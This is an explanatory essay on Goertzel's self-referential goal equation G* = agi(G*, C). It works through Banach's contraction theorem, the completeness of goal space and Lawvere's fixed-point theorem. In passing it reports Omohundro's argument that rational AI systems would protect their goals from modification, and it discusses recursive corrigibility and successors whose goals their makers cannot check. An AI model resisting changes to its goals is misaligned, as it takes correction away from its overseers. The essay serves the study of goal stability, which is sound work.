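# Goals defined as the goal of producing an agent that pursues the same goal

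## What would it mean for a goal to be the goal of producing an agent that pursues it?

The equation G* = agi(G*, C) has a goal, G*, as its unknown. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problems), wrote it in a blog post of 15 May 2013, *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs*. It means that G* is the goal of creating an AGI system that can adequately figure out how to achieve G*. Someone who holds this goal wants to create an agent that can achieve the same goal.

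In the notation, G stands for any goal, such as eradicating malaria. C stands for the resources within which the new system operates, presumably computing power, memory and time, though Goertzel does not spell this out. agi(G, C) is the goal of creating a system that, within C, adequately figures out how to achieve G. In the malaria example, agi(G, C) is the goal of an engineer who sets out to build a machine for eradicating malaria, not the machine itself.

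Since agi takes a goal and returns a goal, we can apply it to its own output. If G is the goal of eradicating malaria, agi(agi(G, C), C) is the goal of creating a system that can figure out how to create a system that can figure out how to eradicate malaria. Each further application adds another system to this chain. A goal solves the equation if applying agi to it leaves it unchanged.

### Goals, distances and fixed points

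The 2013 post does not define "goal". Hudson (2025) gives a fairly standard definition in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper on AI systems that accept changes to their goals. It defines a goal as a reward function paired with a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world, an action and the state that follows. The discount factor is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Goertzel has lately been more interested in what it takes for a system to have a goal. In *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026), he calls a goal "stored" when a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system, "stable" when the system's deliberate changes to itself do not drift away from it, and "possessed" when the system's own processes would rebuild it after somebody deleted it. The equation needs only some account of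 what goals are, but any claim that two agents share a goal also needs an account of what it is to have one.

Goal space is the set of all goals under consideration, together with a distance that measures how different two goals are. Suppose a goal gives every possible outcome a score between 0 and 1, and the distance between two goals is the average gap between the scores they give to the same outcome. Then "eradicate malaria by the end of 2040" and "eradicate malaria by the end of 2041" are close together, because they disagree only about outcomes in which the disease vanishes during 2041. If the distance were the largest gap instead, the same two goals would be as far apart as any two goals can be. The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal, but Goertzel does not specify one. The equals sign between G* and agi(G*, C) means that the distance between them is zero, even if they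 are worded differently.

A successor is an agent that another agent builds or becomes by modifying itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, give a reason for using one word for both. To such an agent, its own future self is just another part of the environment, so they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure one's own goals stay the same.

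Goertzel's definition of agi requires only that a system can figure out how to achieve a goal. Such a system might not try to achieve it, just as a locksmith can work out how to burgle a house without trying to burgle it. But Goertzel's question is about systems that go on respecting a goal, so the definition fits his purpose only if it also requires the successor to pursue the goal.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1", applied repeatedly starting from 10, gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, and so on, approaching 2. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on, also approaching 2. Applying the rule to 2 gives 2, so 2 is the fixed point, the solution of x = x/2 + 1. Although x is on both sides, the equation isn't viciously circular, because it states a condition that exactly one number meets.

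Not every rule has exactly one fixed point. "Add 1" has none because it changes every number, while every number is a fixed point of "multiply by 1", so the equation x = x doesn't single one out. Goertzel's proposal replaces the numbers with goals and the rule with agi. He expects the result to resemble halving and adding 1, which has exactly one fixed point, and he bases this on a theorem about functions that shrink distances.

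### Where the equation came from

Goertzel (2008) described a problem he called goal drift in a post of 30 August 2008, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. An AI system starts with a top-level goal, revises its own code bit by bit, and ends up with different goals as a side effect of the revisions. In the paper that the post announced, he represented self-referential goals by hypersets, which are sets that may contain themselves, and treated self-modification as the repeated application of a function, two ideas he used again in 2013. He cautioned that he had proved nothing, despite the mathematical language, and left open how severe goal drift would be in practice.

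Goertzel was worried that a system would lose its goal by accident. In the same year, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently rational systems would protect their utility functions (the scoring of outcomes by which they choose) from modification. The two views are compatible, because a system may try to protect its goal and still lose it if it cannot foresee the effects of its own edits.

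In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (March 2010), Goertzel called a system steadfast if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period, and he separated the problem of making a system steadfast from the problem of choosing good goals for it. His design placed a goal evaluator outside the system to rate possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. He compared the evaluator to a parent who keeps nagging. An evaluator built the same way would need its own evaluator, and Goertzel conceded that this chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, perhaps in a human being or in hard-wired code.

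The same post contains a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that comes closer to the later equation. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would try to maximise a given goal function and that "it will provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies". The words in parentheses mean that each version of the AI must also pass on the requirement to preserve the property. This self-referring requirement replaces the regress of evaluators. One can think of G* = agi(G*, C) as Yudkowsky's property with the goal function removed, leaving only the requirement to pass itself on.

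Goertzel arrived at the equation while considering when an AGI system that creates new systems, or modifies itself, in pursuit of certain goals can be reasonably confident that its creations will continue to respect those goals. His example was the goal of creating amazing new things without harming anybody. The people who build the first system have the same question about all the systems that descend from it. He described his answer at that stage as "more like philosophy/poetry using the language of math, rather than real math".

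Goertzel's later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), again uses fixed-point theorems but not the 2013 equation, and its references do not include the 2013 post. It applies the theorems to a function that carries a whole system (modelled as a probability distribution over its possible states) from one period to the next. At a fixed point of that function, the system's goals have settled. Eradicating malaria could be a settled goal in this sense, though it has nothing to do with agents. This bears on how much the 2013 equation can show, because a goal's staying the same while agents change does not obviously imply that the goal is about an agent with that same goal, or vice versa.

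### Means, copies and the goal itself

Demski and Garrabrant compare building successors to royal succession. The comparison is also useful here, because three quite different kings might each say that he wants an heir who wants what he wants.

Suppose a king wants a cathedral finished but will not live to see it. He hopes for an heir who also wants it finished, since such an heir will probably go on paying the masons. The heir's goal matters to him only as a means. This is the ordinary case, and it includes Omohundro's argument that a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent share it, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) restates. If a greedy heir would finish the cathedral sooner, for the sake of the pilgrims' money, the king should prefer the greedy heir. Nick Tarleton wrote in a comment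 under Goertzel's 2008 post that keeping G as a goal is nearly always the best way to bring G about, but that logically it need not be, and he saw no reason for the system to keep G in the exceptions. He added that any further goal the system must trade off against being helpful, such as protecting its goals, would make it somewhat less helpful.

An agent with the goal G* only needs its successor to share that goal. The successor could have an entirely different design, run on different hardware and reason by different methods, and still satisfy G* fully. A king who wants an heir in his own image has a different goal, because he wants the heir to resemble him in every respect, including his face, temper and handwriting. If the likeness is good enough, the heir will share the king's goals too, including the wish for an heir in his own image.

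The last king wants only an heir who wants an heir, and so on. This is the pure form, G* = agi(G*, C), in which the goal is only to produce an agent with that same goal. Hudson calls a goal "basic" when the reward does not depend on which goals the agent has before and after an action, with everything else held equal. The goal of building the cathedral is basic, and an agent that pursues it protects that goal only for the cathedral's sake. When the successor is the agent's own later self, a pure-form goal cannot be basic on any natural reading, because it is about the later self's goal.

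Goertzel thought the pure form was probably not very interesting "apart from a certain novelty value", and went on to a mixed form that adds an ordinary goal, I. Let agi(G, I, C) be the goal of creating an AGI that can adequately figure out how to achieve both G and I within resources C. The mixed form is then the goal G* = agi(G*, I, C). In this version, the king wants an heir who will work on the cathedral and also raise an heir of the same kind. For an AI, Goertzel's example of I is creating new things without harming anyone.

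Read literally, the mixed form doesn't require the first agent to work on I itself. That agent's only goal is G*, which is to create a successor that can achieve both G* and I. From the second agent onwards, each agent passes on both. Goertzel's iteration avoids this gap in practice because it begins with an agent that has both I and a starting goal G.

The safety literature already contains a definition with the same structure. Hudson calls a goal corrigible, roughly, if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes to its goal that arrive through designated channels. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. "Recursively corrigible" thus appears in its own definition alongside an ordinary requirement, corrigibility, much as G* appears alongside I. However, many different goals could be recursively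 corrigible, whereas Goertzel's equation is supposed to pick out one goal.

### What has to hold for there to be such a goal

The first question is whether such a goal exists. An equation with an unknown on both sides may have no solution. For example, no number equals itself plus 1. Goertzel's argument that a solution exists depends on how agi affects the distances between goals, and on goal space having no gaps where a solution should be.

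Even if a solution exists, it still has to be stated, and "create a system that can figure out how to create a system that can figure out how to…" never ends when written out in full. Goertzel suggests that hypersets allow a compact description. Whether a computer could work with the goal is a separate question. An endless expansion doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the decimals of one third never end, yet a very short program can print as many of them as one likes. In his 2013 post, however, Goertzel thinks that closing the gaps in goal space probably requires admitting goals that only infinitely long programs could compute. An ordinary computer could then approximate G* but never quite achieve it.

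The remark about novelty value obscures a more serious worry, that the goal may lack content. Every number satisfies x = x, so the equation doesn't narrow down what x is. Suppose an agent sets out to achieve the pure form and builds a machine that only plays chess. We would like to say that the agent has failed, but to say so we have to know what the machine was meant to do, and the only available answer is that it was meant to achieve G*.

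The construction was meant to preserve a goal, but it is unclear how much of the original goal remains in a line of agents that approaches G*. In the numerical example, 10 and 0 both led to 2. Terren, a commenter on the 2013 post, thought that programs that create programs would be extremely sensitive to small errors. He also thought that a goal written in some formalism keeps its meaning only while the context stays fixed, and that the next iteration might change that context. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, lists as an open question how far goal preservation and related requirements persist when mechanisms based on large language models are revised and reused over long sequences of updates.

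An agent might also build exactly the right successor and be unable to tell. A successor is worth building mainly if it is more capable than its maker, and as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the maker then has to trust it without being able to predict precisely what it will do. Someone who wanted malaria gone could at least check the result by counting cases afterwards, but an agent with the pure form of the goal has to find out what its successor's goal is.

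## Why might repeated agent-building settle on such a goal?

Goertzel's argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Stefan Banach proved in his thesis of 1920. Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, calls it the most basic fixed-point theorem in analysis. It is about contractions. A function F is a contraction if there is a single number k, at least 0 and less than 1, such that for all points x and y

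d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y),

where d is the distance. Halving and adding 1 is a contraction with k = 1/2. For example, 10 and 0 are 10 apart, and the rule turns them into 6 and 1, which are 5 apart.

By Banach's theorem, a contraction on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying the contraction from any starting point converges to that point. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

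### The proof and the error bound

Let F(X) = agi(X, C), and suppose that F is a contraction. For any starting goal G_0, let G_1 = F(G_0), G_2 = F(G_1), and so on.

F turns G_0 and G_1 into G_1 and G_2, so the distance from G_1 to G_2 is at most k times the distance from G_0 to G_1. Repeating this n times gives

d(G_n, G_(n+1)) ≤ k^n · d(G_0, G_1).

Shrinking steps can still add up to an endless journey, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, so the proof has to add them up. For m greater than n, the direct distance from G_n to G_m is no longer than the route through all the goals in between. Hence

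d(G_n, G_m) ≤ (k^n + k^(n+1) + … + k^(m−1)) · d(G_0, G_1) ≤ k^n · d(G_0, G_1) / (1 − k).

The last expression goes to zero as n grows, however large m is. The goals therefore get arbitrarily close to one another, and if goal space is complete, they converge to a limit, G*.

The limit G* is a fixed point of F. Since d(F(G_n), F(G*)) is at most k · d(G_n, G*), which goes to zero, the goals F(G_0), F(G_1), F(G_2), … approach F(G*). These are the goals G_1, G_2, G_3, …, which approach G*. A sequence can't have two limits, so F(G*) = G*.

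G* is the only fixed point. If H were another, then d(G*, H) = d(F(G*), F(H)) ≤ k · d(G*, H). Since k is below 1, this distance must be zero, so H = G*. The starting goals of eradicating malaria and of spreading it would therefore both lead to the same G*.

Letting m grow without limit in the inequality above gives an error bound:

d(G_n, G*) ≤ k^n · d(G_0, G_1) / (1 − k).

Suppose k = 0.5 and the first step is 0.4. After n steps the distance to G* is at most 0.8 · 0.5^n, which is about 0.0016 after nine steps and 0.0008 after ten, so ten steps are enough to get within 0.001. With the same first step, guaranteeing this accuracy would take 79 steps if k were 0.9, and 1,055 if k were 0.99.

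A second bound uses only the most recent step: d(G_n, G*) ≤ k · d(G_(n−1), G_n) / (1 − k). NTNU's *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications* calls it the posterior estimate, because one can use it only after computing the step. If k is 0.5, G_n is no further from G* than from G_(n−1). If k is 0.99, two successive goals could be 0.001 apart while the later one is still 0.099 from G*. So even when the goals have nearly stopped changing, we know little about how close they are to G* unless we know k.

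Goertzel left open how well each system has to solve its problem for the argument to work. If the premise is true, we can answer part of this. Suppose each new goal misses its target, F of the previous goal, by at most δ. Then at each step the distance to G* is at most k times the old distance plus δ, and in the long run it is at most about δ/(1 − k). For δ = 0.01, that bound is 0.02 if k is 0.5, but 1 if k is 0.99, which is useless on a scale where no two goals are more than 1 apart. Old errors fade under a contraction, so Terren, the commenter who expected small errors to have large effects, was in effect doubting that agi is a contraction.

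### What the premise has to be

The premise in *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs* is that if two goals G and H are a distance D apart, then, "generally speaking", agi(G, C) and agi(H, C) are less than k · D apart "for some k". As written, this is too weak to guarantee a fixed point. For example, adding 1 to a number leaves all distances unchanged, so it satisfies the condition with k = 1.1, but it has no fixed point. Goertzel evidently means a k below 1, since his reason is that one quantity changes by less than another, and he states the condition correctly in the 2024 paper on metagoals.

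Even if agi shrinks every distance, it may have no fixed point. Conrad's example is the rule that turns x into x + 1/x, on the numbers from 1 upward. It multiplies the distance between any two different numbers x and y by 1 − 1/(xy), which is below 1. Yet the rule has no fixed point, because it always adds something. Starting from 1, it gives 2, 2.5, 2.9, about 3.24, and so on. The steps keep getting smaller, but the square of the number grows by more than 2 each time, so after 5,000 steps the number has passed 100 and is still rising. The rule never settles, even though the space has no gaps, because the factor 1 − 1/(xy) gets as close to 1 as we like for large x and y, so no single k below 1 covers all pairs. A line of goals could also go through ever smaller revisions without settling.

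"Generally speaking" is also a problem, because the theorem needs the inequality to hold for every pair. For example, a rule on the numbers from 0 to 1 could send every number below 1/2 to 0 and every other number to 1. About 99.5 per cent of pairs less than 0.01 apart would end up at the same point, but the few pairs that straddle 1/2 would end up as far apart as possible, and the rule would have two fixed points, 0 and 1.

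Goertzel allowed that some more complex property might hold instead, and Conrad gives some weaker conditions that would do:

- In a compact space, one where every infinite sequence has a subsequence with a limit in the space, shrinking every distance is enough. The proof gives no error bound, however.
- The function need not be a contraction if applying it several times is one. The rule that turns x into e^(−x) takes −2 and 0, which are 2 apart, to numbers about 6.4 apart, but applying it twice shrinks every distance to at most about 0.37 of what it was. So agi could increase some distances in one generation if, say, ten generations together reduced them all.
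- The function may be a contraction only in one region, if it never takes a point out of that region. The cosine is a contraction on the numbers from 0 to 1 but not on the whole line. This may be why Goertzel speaks of starting "close enough" to G*, which the full theorem doesn't require.

### From goals to systems and back

Goertzel bases the premise on the claim that AGI systems generalise well, so a moderate change in a system's goal requires a smaller change in the system itself. This is somewhat plausible. A capable assistant can switch from planning a malaria campaign to planning a measles campaign without relearning how to read, reason or make budgets.

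But the reason compares a change of goal with a change of system, whereas the theorem compares goals with goals, and agi(G, C) is a goal. Let S(G) be the system that a builder would make for G, and let e be a distance between systems. Goertzel's reason is then that e(S(G), S(H)) is at most k₁ · d(G, H), for some k₁ below 1. To get from there to the premise we need a bridging assumption, that the goals of building two systems differ by at most k₂ times the difference between the systems:

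d(agi(G, C), agi(H, C)) ≤ k₂ · e(S(G), S(H)).

Together these make agi a contraction if k₁ · k₂ is below 1. A k₁ below 1 means nothing by itself, because systems and goals have no common unit of distance. Measuring systems in units ten times as large makes k₁ ten times smaller and k₂ ten times larger.

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind about mean-field games, which model very large crowds. One function maps the crowd's behaviour to the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for a single member. Another maps that policy to the behaviour of a crowd whose members all follow it. If the functions multiply distances by at most c₁ and c₂ respectively, and c₁ · c₂ is below 1, applying them in turn repeatedly leads to a single equilibrium.

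### When a small change of goal needs a very different system

One autopilot has to land an aircraft, and another has to land it even after both engines have failed. Their goals differ only on rare outcomes, so the average gap between their scores is tiny, but the second autopilot needs abilities that the first doesn't.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect reward, has more exact examples. In one from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), the reward is c times x, so the agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 0.001 to 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, but changing it from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses it. Goertzel's reason therefore holds even for large changes in c that keep its sign, but fails badly near zero, where a tiny change can flip the sign.

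*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that such jumps should be expected wherever two or more actions tie for best. An arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the only best action, so an agent that was choosing another has to switch. If the agent was choosing at random among m tied actions, the switch moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half. Where the best action is unique, and stays unique for all nearby rewards, the policy changes continuously. The value of an action, meaning the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking it, can change by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much as the reward, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, adding 0.01 to every reward adds 0.1 to every value.

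A defender of Goertzel could answer that these are changes in behaviour, and that the system's code has barely changed. Only one number in the reward function is different, and the learning program is the same. That makes k₁ small but k₂ large, since two nearly identical programs may now do opposite things, and a builder who wants one has good reason not to want the other.

If C includes a limit on memory, a further difficulty arises, because only finitely many different programs fit into a finite memory. Cui and Koeppl prove that if the choice of policy in their games has only finitely many possible results, the combined function is either constant or not a contraction. The same reasoning applies to S. If goals are scores between 0 and 1, we can change any goal gradually into any other. As we do, a choice among finitely many systems either stays the same or jumps. At a jump, two goals that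 are as close as we like get systems a fixed distance apart, so no k₁ is large enough. Goertzel's reason could then hold strictly only if the same system served for every goal. A general system that takes instructions doesn't meet this condition, because the instruction is part of what the memory contains, so systems with different instructions are different systems.

Cui and Koeppl get their contraction back by making the choice of actions partly random. They reward the agent for staying close to a default policy, with a weight called the temperature, so the probabilities of its actions vary smoothly. If the temperature is high enough, the combined function is a contraction. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) has a similar result for games that go on forever. The drawback is that at very high temperatures the policy approaches the default whatever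 the rewards are. A builder who chose systems this way would make agi less sensitive to the goal by giving the goal less weight, which is not what Goertzel had in mind.

### Comparing the goals directly

We could also ask how differently agi(G, C) and agi(H, C) score the same outcome, without using a distance between systems. The answer depends on how we interpret agi.

On the literal reading, the successor only has to be able to figure out how to achieve the goal. A sufficiently general system can do this for both G and H, so an outcome containing such a system scores high on both agi(G, C) and agi(H, C), and the two goals nearly coincide. I think this is the best case for the premise. But this reading makes agi(G, C) nearly the same for every G, since it becomes the goal of building something generally capable, and Goertzel's purpose requires a different reading.

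Suppose instead that the successor has to pursue exactly the right goal. Let G and H be 0.01 apart, and suppose that 5 per cent of outcomes contain a successor that pursues G and a different 5 per cent contain one that pursues H. Then agi(G, C) and agi(H, C) disagree completely about 10 per cent of outcomes, so they are 0.1 apart, ten times as far apart as G and H.

Suppose instead that agi(G, C) gives partial credit, scoring an outcome 1 − d(G, X) if it contains a successor with the goal X and 0 if it contains no successor. For any X, d(G, X) and d(H, X) differ by at most d(G, H), so the scores from agi(G, C) and agi(H, C) also differ by at most d(G, H), and they are equal where there is no successor. If outcomes without a successor have 20 per cent of the weight in the average, agi is a contraction with k = 0.8. So the premise can be true of a fairly sensible distance between goals. But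 this result doesn't depend on generality, and whoever weights the outcomes chooses the 20 per cent figure.

### Support for the premise

Terren's comment seems to be the only published defence or criticism of the premise. Goertzel's 2024 paper doesn't defend it, but treats contraction as something the system should bring about by following a metagoal (a goal about how its other goals may change). Under this metagoal, each change to the system's goals must be at most c times as large as the last, for some c below 1. This is only the first step of Banach's proof, for one sequence of goals. It makes that sequence settle in a complete space, but two systems that both obey the metagoal need not come any closer to each other. For example, two systems that never change their goals both obey it, and their goals stay as far apart as they were at the start. Goertzel also argues that the whole system's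 evolution is a contraction on average, which doesn't follow from the metagoal alone. He lists ways in which this argument could fail, including sudden jumps, a misleading choice of distance, and several stable outcomes.

Research on retraining is a useful comparison. For example, a lender's model affects who applies for loans, and the lender then trains the next model on those applicants. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining settles on one stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond, β how smooth the loss (the model's measure of error) is, and γ, no longer a discount factor, how sharply the loss curves. With ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.4. With the same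 β and γ, the guarantee no longer holds if ε is 0.5 or more. Nobody has identified or estimated the corresponding quantities for agi.

### Nested goals

Conrad also describes a converse of Banach's theorem. If a function has exactly one fixed point, and so does each function we get by repeating it, then some distance makes the space complete and the function a contraction. Such a distance exists even for doubling, which has 0 as its only fixed point but moves numbers apart under the usual distance. So the claim that agi is a contraction has little content until someone specifies the distance, preferably for reasons independent of the theorem.

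Here is an example in which the distance does all the work. Let a be some ordinary goal and let M mean "make an agent with this goal". The goals are a, M(a), M(M(a)) and so on. Count depth from the outside, starting at 0, and say that two different goals are 2^(−n) apart if they first differ at depth n. Then a and M(a) are 1 apart, because they differ at once, while M(a) and M(M(a)) both begin with M and are 1/2 apart. Putting another M in front of two goals moves their first difference one level deeper and so halves the distance between them. M is therefore a contraction with k = 1/2. (The limit would be an unending nest of Ms, which isn't on the list, so the list is not complete.)

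We have learned nothing about agents from this calculation, because it used no facts about how they generalise or how well they build other agents. If we had used 3^(−n) instead of 2^(−n), k would have been 1/3. If we had taken the distance to be the difference in the number of Ms, M would have left every distance unchanged, just as adding 1 does, and the theorem wouldn't have applied. The distance 2^(−n) also makes some opposed goals very close. Suppose a is the goal of eradicating malaria, and we add to the list a goal b, spreading malaria. With ten Ms in front of each, the two goals are less than 0.001 apart, although one chain of agents ends in eradicating malaria and the other in spreading it.

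By Banach's theorem, the goals in the example approach G*, the unending nest, as we add Ms, but a line of successful agents moves away from it. An agent with the goal M(M(a)) that succeeds builds an agent with the goal M(a), which builds an agent with the goal a. Each agent's goal has one M fewer than its maker's, so the distance to G* doubles with every generation. For a line of agents to move towards G*, each would have to give its successor a goal with one more M than its own. An agent with the goal M(a) that did so would have failed, since it was supposed to make an agent with the goal a.

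## What must the space of goals contain for the limit to exist?

The proof of Banach's theorem uses completeness only once, to show that goals that get closer and closer together approach some goal in the space. Without completeness, a contraction may have no fixed point. For example, the rule that turns x into x/2 + 1/x takes every fraction between 1 and 2 to a fraction between 1 and 2, and it at least halves the distance between any two of them, so it is a contraction. Starting from 1, it gives 3/2, 17/12, 577/408, and so on. A fixed point would have to satisfy x² = 2, but no fraction does. The sequence approaches √2, which is outside the space of fractions.

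A Cauchy sequence is one whose members get arbitrarily close to one another, and in a complete space every such sequence has a limit. The nested goals a, M(a), M(M(a)), … form a Cauchy sequence. If M^n(a) is the goal a with n Ms in front, then M^n(a) and M^m(a) are 2^(−n) apart whenever m is greater than n, and this distance goes to zero as n grows. But no goal in the sequence is its limit, because M^k(a) stays 2^(−k) away from every later goal. M also has no fixed point in the sequence, because M(x) always has one more M than x.

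### What a completion adds

A standard construction called completion fills the gaps in any metric space, and it also turns the fractions into the real numbers. Let every Cauchy sequence of goals stand for a goal. Two sequences stand for the same goal if the distance between their nth members goes to zero as n grows. The sequence a, a, a, … stands for the old goal a, and a Cauchy sequence that had no limit stands for a new goal, which is its limit.

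With one basic goal and M, this adds exactly one goal. Suppose a Cauchy sequence contains some M^k(a) infinitely often. Every other goal on the list is at least 2^(−k) away from M^k(a), so from some point on, the sequence contains only M^k(a), and it stands for an old goal. If no goal appears infinitely often, the number of Ms grows without limit. Any two such sequences get arbitrarily close to each other, so they all stand for one new goal, M(M(M(…))). Putting another M in front of every member gives another such sequence, so M leaves the new goal unchanged, which makes it the missing fixed point.

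In *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, Kauffman draws the same thing as an infinite nest of boxes, which looks no different when we put another box around it. He imagines a reader objecting that each new box goes on the outside, so the dots that mean "and so on" should go there too. That would be a different figure, with an innermost box and no outermost one, and putting another box around it would change it.

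The reader's objection matters for goals as well, because the completion depends on the distance. If we measured depth from the inside and b were a second basic goal, M^n(a) and M^n(b) would differ at the innermost level and so stay 1 apart for every n. The completion would then add two goals, one built outwards from a and the other from b. Neither would be much use to an agent, because a goal with an innermost request but no outermost one doesn't specify what to do first. With depth measured from the outside, the completion adds only one goal, even when b is on the list.

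### Goals without programs

So far the completion has added only a goal that we can describe in a few words. This changes when each generation has work of its own to do. Let p be the goal of eradicating malaria and q the goal of eradicating measles. Let P(x) mean "pursue p and make an agent with the goal x", and let Q(x) mean the same with q in place of p. Then P(Q(Q(a))) is the goal of an agent that works on malaria and wants to be followed by two generations of agents that work on measles, and then by an agent with the goal a.

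Cutting off an infinite sequence of Ps and Qs after n letters and putting *a* at the end gives a finite goal. As n grows, these finite goals form a Cauchy sequence, so the completion contains a goal for the whole infinite sequence. If two infinite sequences first differ at depth n, their goals are 2^(−n) apart, so the completion contains a separate goal for every infinite sequence.

Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no numbered list can contain every infinite sequence of letters. Given any such list, we can construct a sequence whose nth letter differs from the nth letter of the nth sequence, for every n. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so the list is incomplete. Programs are finite texts, so we can list them all by length and then alphabetically. Therefore, only countably many of the uncountably many sequences have a program that prints them. Yanofsky,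 in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, mentions the same kind of count as a quick proof that some sets of words have no Turing machine (an idealised computer) that recognises them.

This supports the remark in *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs* that a complete goal space probably has to admit uncomputable goals, and the "probably" is a little cautious. By a standard theorem, a complete space is uncountable if every point in it has other points arbitrarily close by. The theorem doesn't apply to the list with only M, because there is a gap around each M^k(a). But if goals are scores for outcomes, as in the malaria example with the two deadlines, we can always change a goal slightly by adjusting its scores. A complete space of such goals is therefore uncountable and has to contain goals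 without programs, though it doesn't follow that G* is one of them.

### Fewer goals may be enough

Completeness is sufficient for a contraction to have a fixed point, but not necessary. For example, we don't need all the real numbers to solve x = x/2 + 1/x. The numbers r + s√2, where r and s are fractions, include the solution √2, even though they leave out π and most other real numbers.

We can limit the number of goals in the same way, by adding only the infinite sequences of Ps and Qs that repeat one block of letters for ever, perhaps after an irregular beginning. The equation x = P(Q(x)) describes an agent that works on malaria and wants a successor that works on measles and wants a successor just like the first agent. Its solution is PQPQPQ…. Whatever finite block of letters we put in front of x, repeating that block for ever solves the equation. Goals defined in terms of one another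 also have repeating solutions. For example, if x = P(y) and y = Q(Q(x)), then x is PQQPQQ… and y is QQPQQP…. There are only countably many repeating sequences, and a short program can generate each one.

The space with only these additions is still incomplete. Consider PQPPQPPPQ…, in which each run of Ps is one longer than the last. We can get as close to it as we like by copying its first thousand or million letters and then writing only Ps, but the sequence itself never settles into a repeating block. (It does have a short program, so being computable and being on this shorter list are different things.)

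Some contractions on the smaller space have no fixed point. For example, one rule corrects the first letter at which a goal departs from PQPPQPPPQ… and changes every later letter to P. Applied repeatedly, it turns PPP… into PQPPP…, then PQPPQPPP…, and so on. If two goals depart from the pattern at the same place, the rule turns them into the same goal. If they depart at different places, they first differ at the earlier one, and applying the rule makes them agree for at least one more letter. The rule therefore at least halves every distance. But it changes every goal in the space, because every goal there departs from the pattern somewhere.

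How much the space of goals must contain depends on what agi does. If agi only adds a layer to a goal, as M does, a modest collection of computable goals is enough. If we know only that agi is a contraction, the space must be complete for us to be sure that agi has a fixed point. The second case applies to Goertzel because he says very little about how agi works.

### Goals of bounded length

An actual agent has finite memory, so it can store goals only up to some length, and a finite alphabet allows only finitely many of these. A finite space has a smallest distance between different goals, so every Cauchy sequence eventually stops changing and the space is complete. Repeatedly applying a contraction on such a space reaches the fixed point in finitely many steps. For example, if the largest distance is 1, the smallest is 2^(−10) and k is 1/2, any two starting goals become the same goal within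 11 steps.

This would make the uncomputable goals unnecessary, but Banach's theorem applies to functions that take a space to itself, and agi may take a goal in a finite space to one outside it. For example, if the language allows at most ten Ms, it contains M^10(a) but not the goal of making an agent with the goal M^10(a). We could give M a fixed point by defining it to leave M^10(a) unchanged. But M^10(a) is the goal of making an agent with the goal M^9(a), so an agent that achieved it would not have produced an agent with its own goal. A language with a phrase like "this very goal" might be able to express the goal of producing an agent with the same goal in very few words.

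### When every way of valuing has its agent

A collection of agents might also be complete in an expressive sense, meaning that for every way of valuing its members, some member values them that way. This differs from completeness in the metric sense, which concerns whether sequences have limits. Ten agents, for example, form a finite space, so they are complete in the metric sense. But they can't be complete in the expressive sense, because there are 1,024 ways to approve of some of the ten and disapprove of the others, and ten agents can have at most ten of these.

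Simple counting is not enough for infinite collections. William Lawvere published a theorem in 1969 that covers them, and Yanofsky restates it in terms of sets and functions. Let T be a set of agents and Y a set of values, and let f(s, t) be the value that agent t gives to agent s. An agent t represents a function g from T to Y if f(s, t) = g(s) for every s in T. By this theorem, if every function from T to Y has an agent that represents it, then every function α from Y to Y has a fixed point.

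The proof takes a few lines. Let g(s) = α(f(s, s)). In words, g takes the value that s gives to itself and applies α to it. By assumption some agent t represents g, so f(s, t) = α(f(s, s)) for every s. This holds for t as well, so

f(t, t) = α(f(t, t)).

The value that t gives to itself is therefore a fixed point of α. Unlike Banach's proof, this one uses no distances, repetition or limit.

Now suppose that the only values are yes and no. Negation swaps them, so it has no fixed point. By the theorem, no collection of agents can contain an agent for every way of approving and disapproving of its members. One missing agent would approve of exactly those members that don't approve of themselves. If it were in the collection, it would approve of itself if and only if it didn't.

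Adding more values doesn't help by itself because, as Yanofsky points out, any set with at least two members has a function to itself without a fixed point. By a result in Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), if all functions count as ways of valuing, a nonempty collection is complete in the expressive sense only if there is just one value, so that every agent values everything equally. A complete collection with more than one value must therefore restrict which ways of valuing are admissible. Yanofsky also notes that the proof needs a representative only for the function g that it constructs, so for a particular α we can get a fixed point from much less than full completeness.

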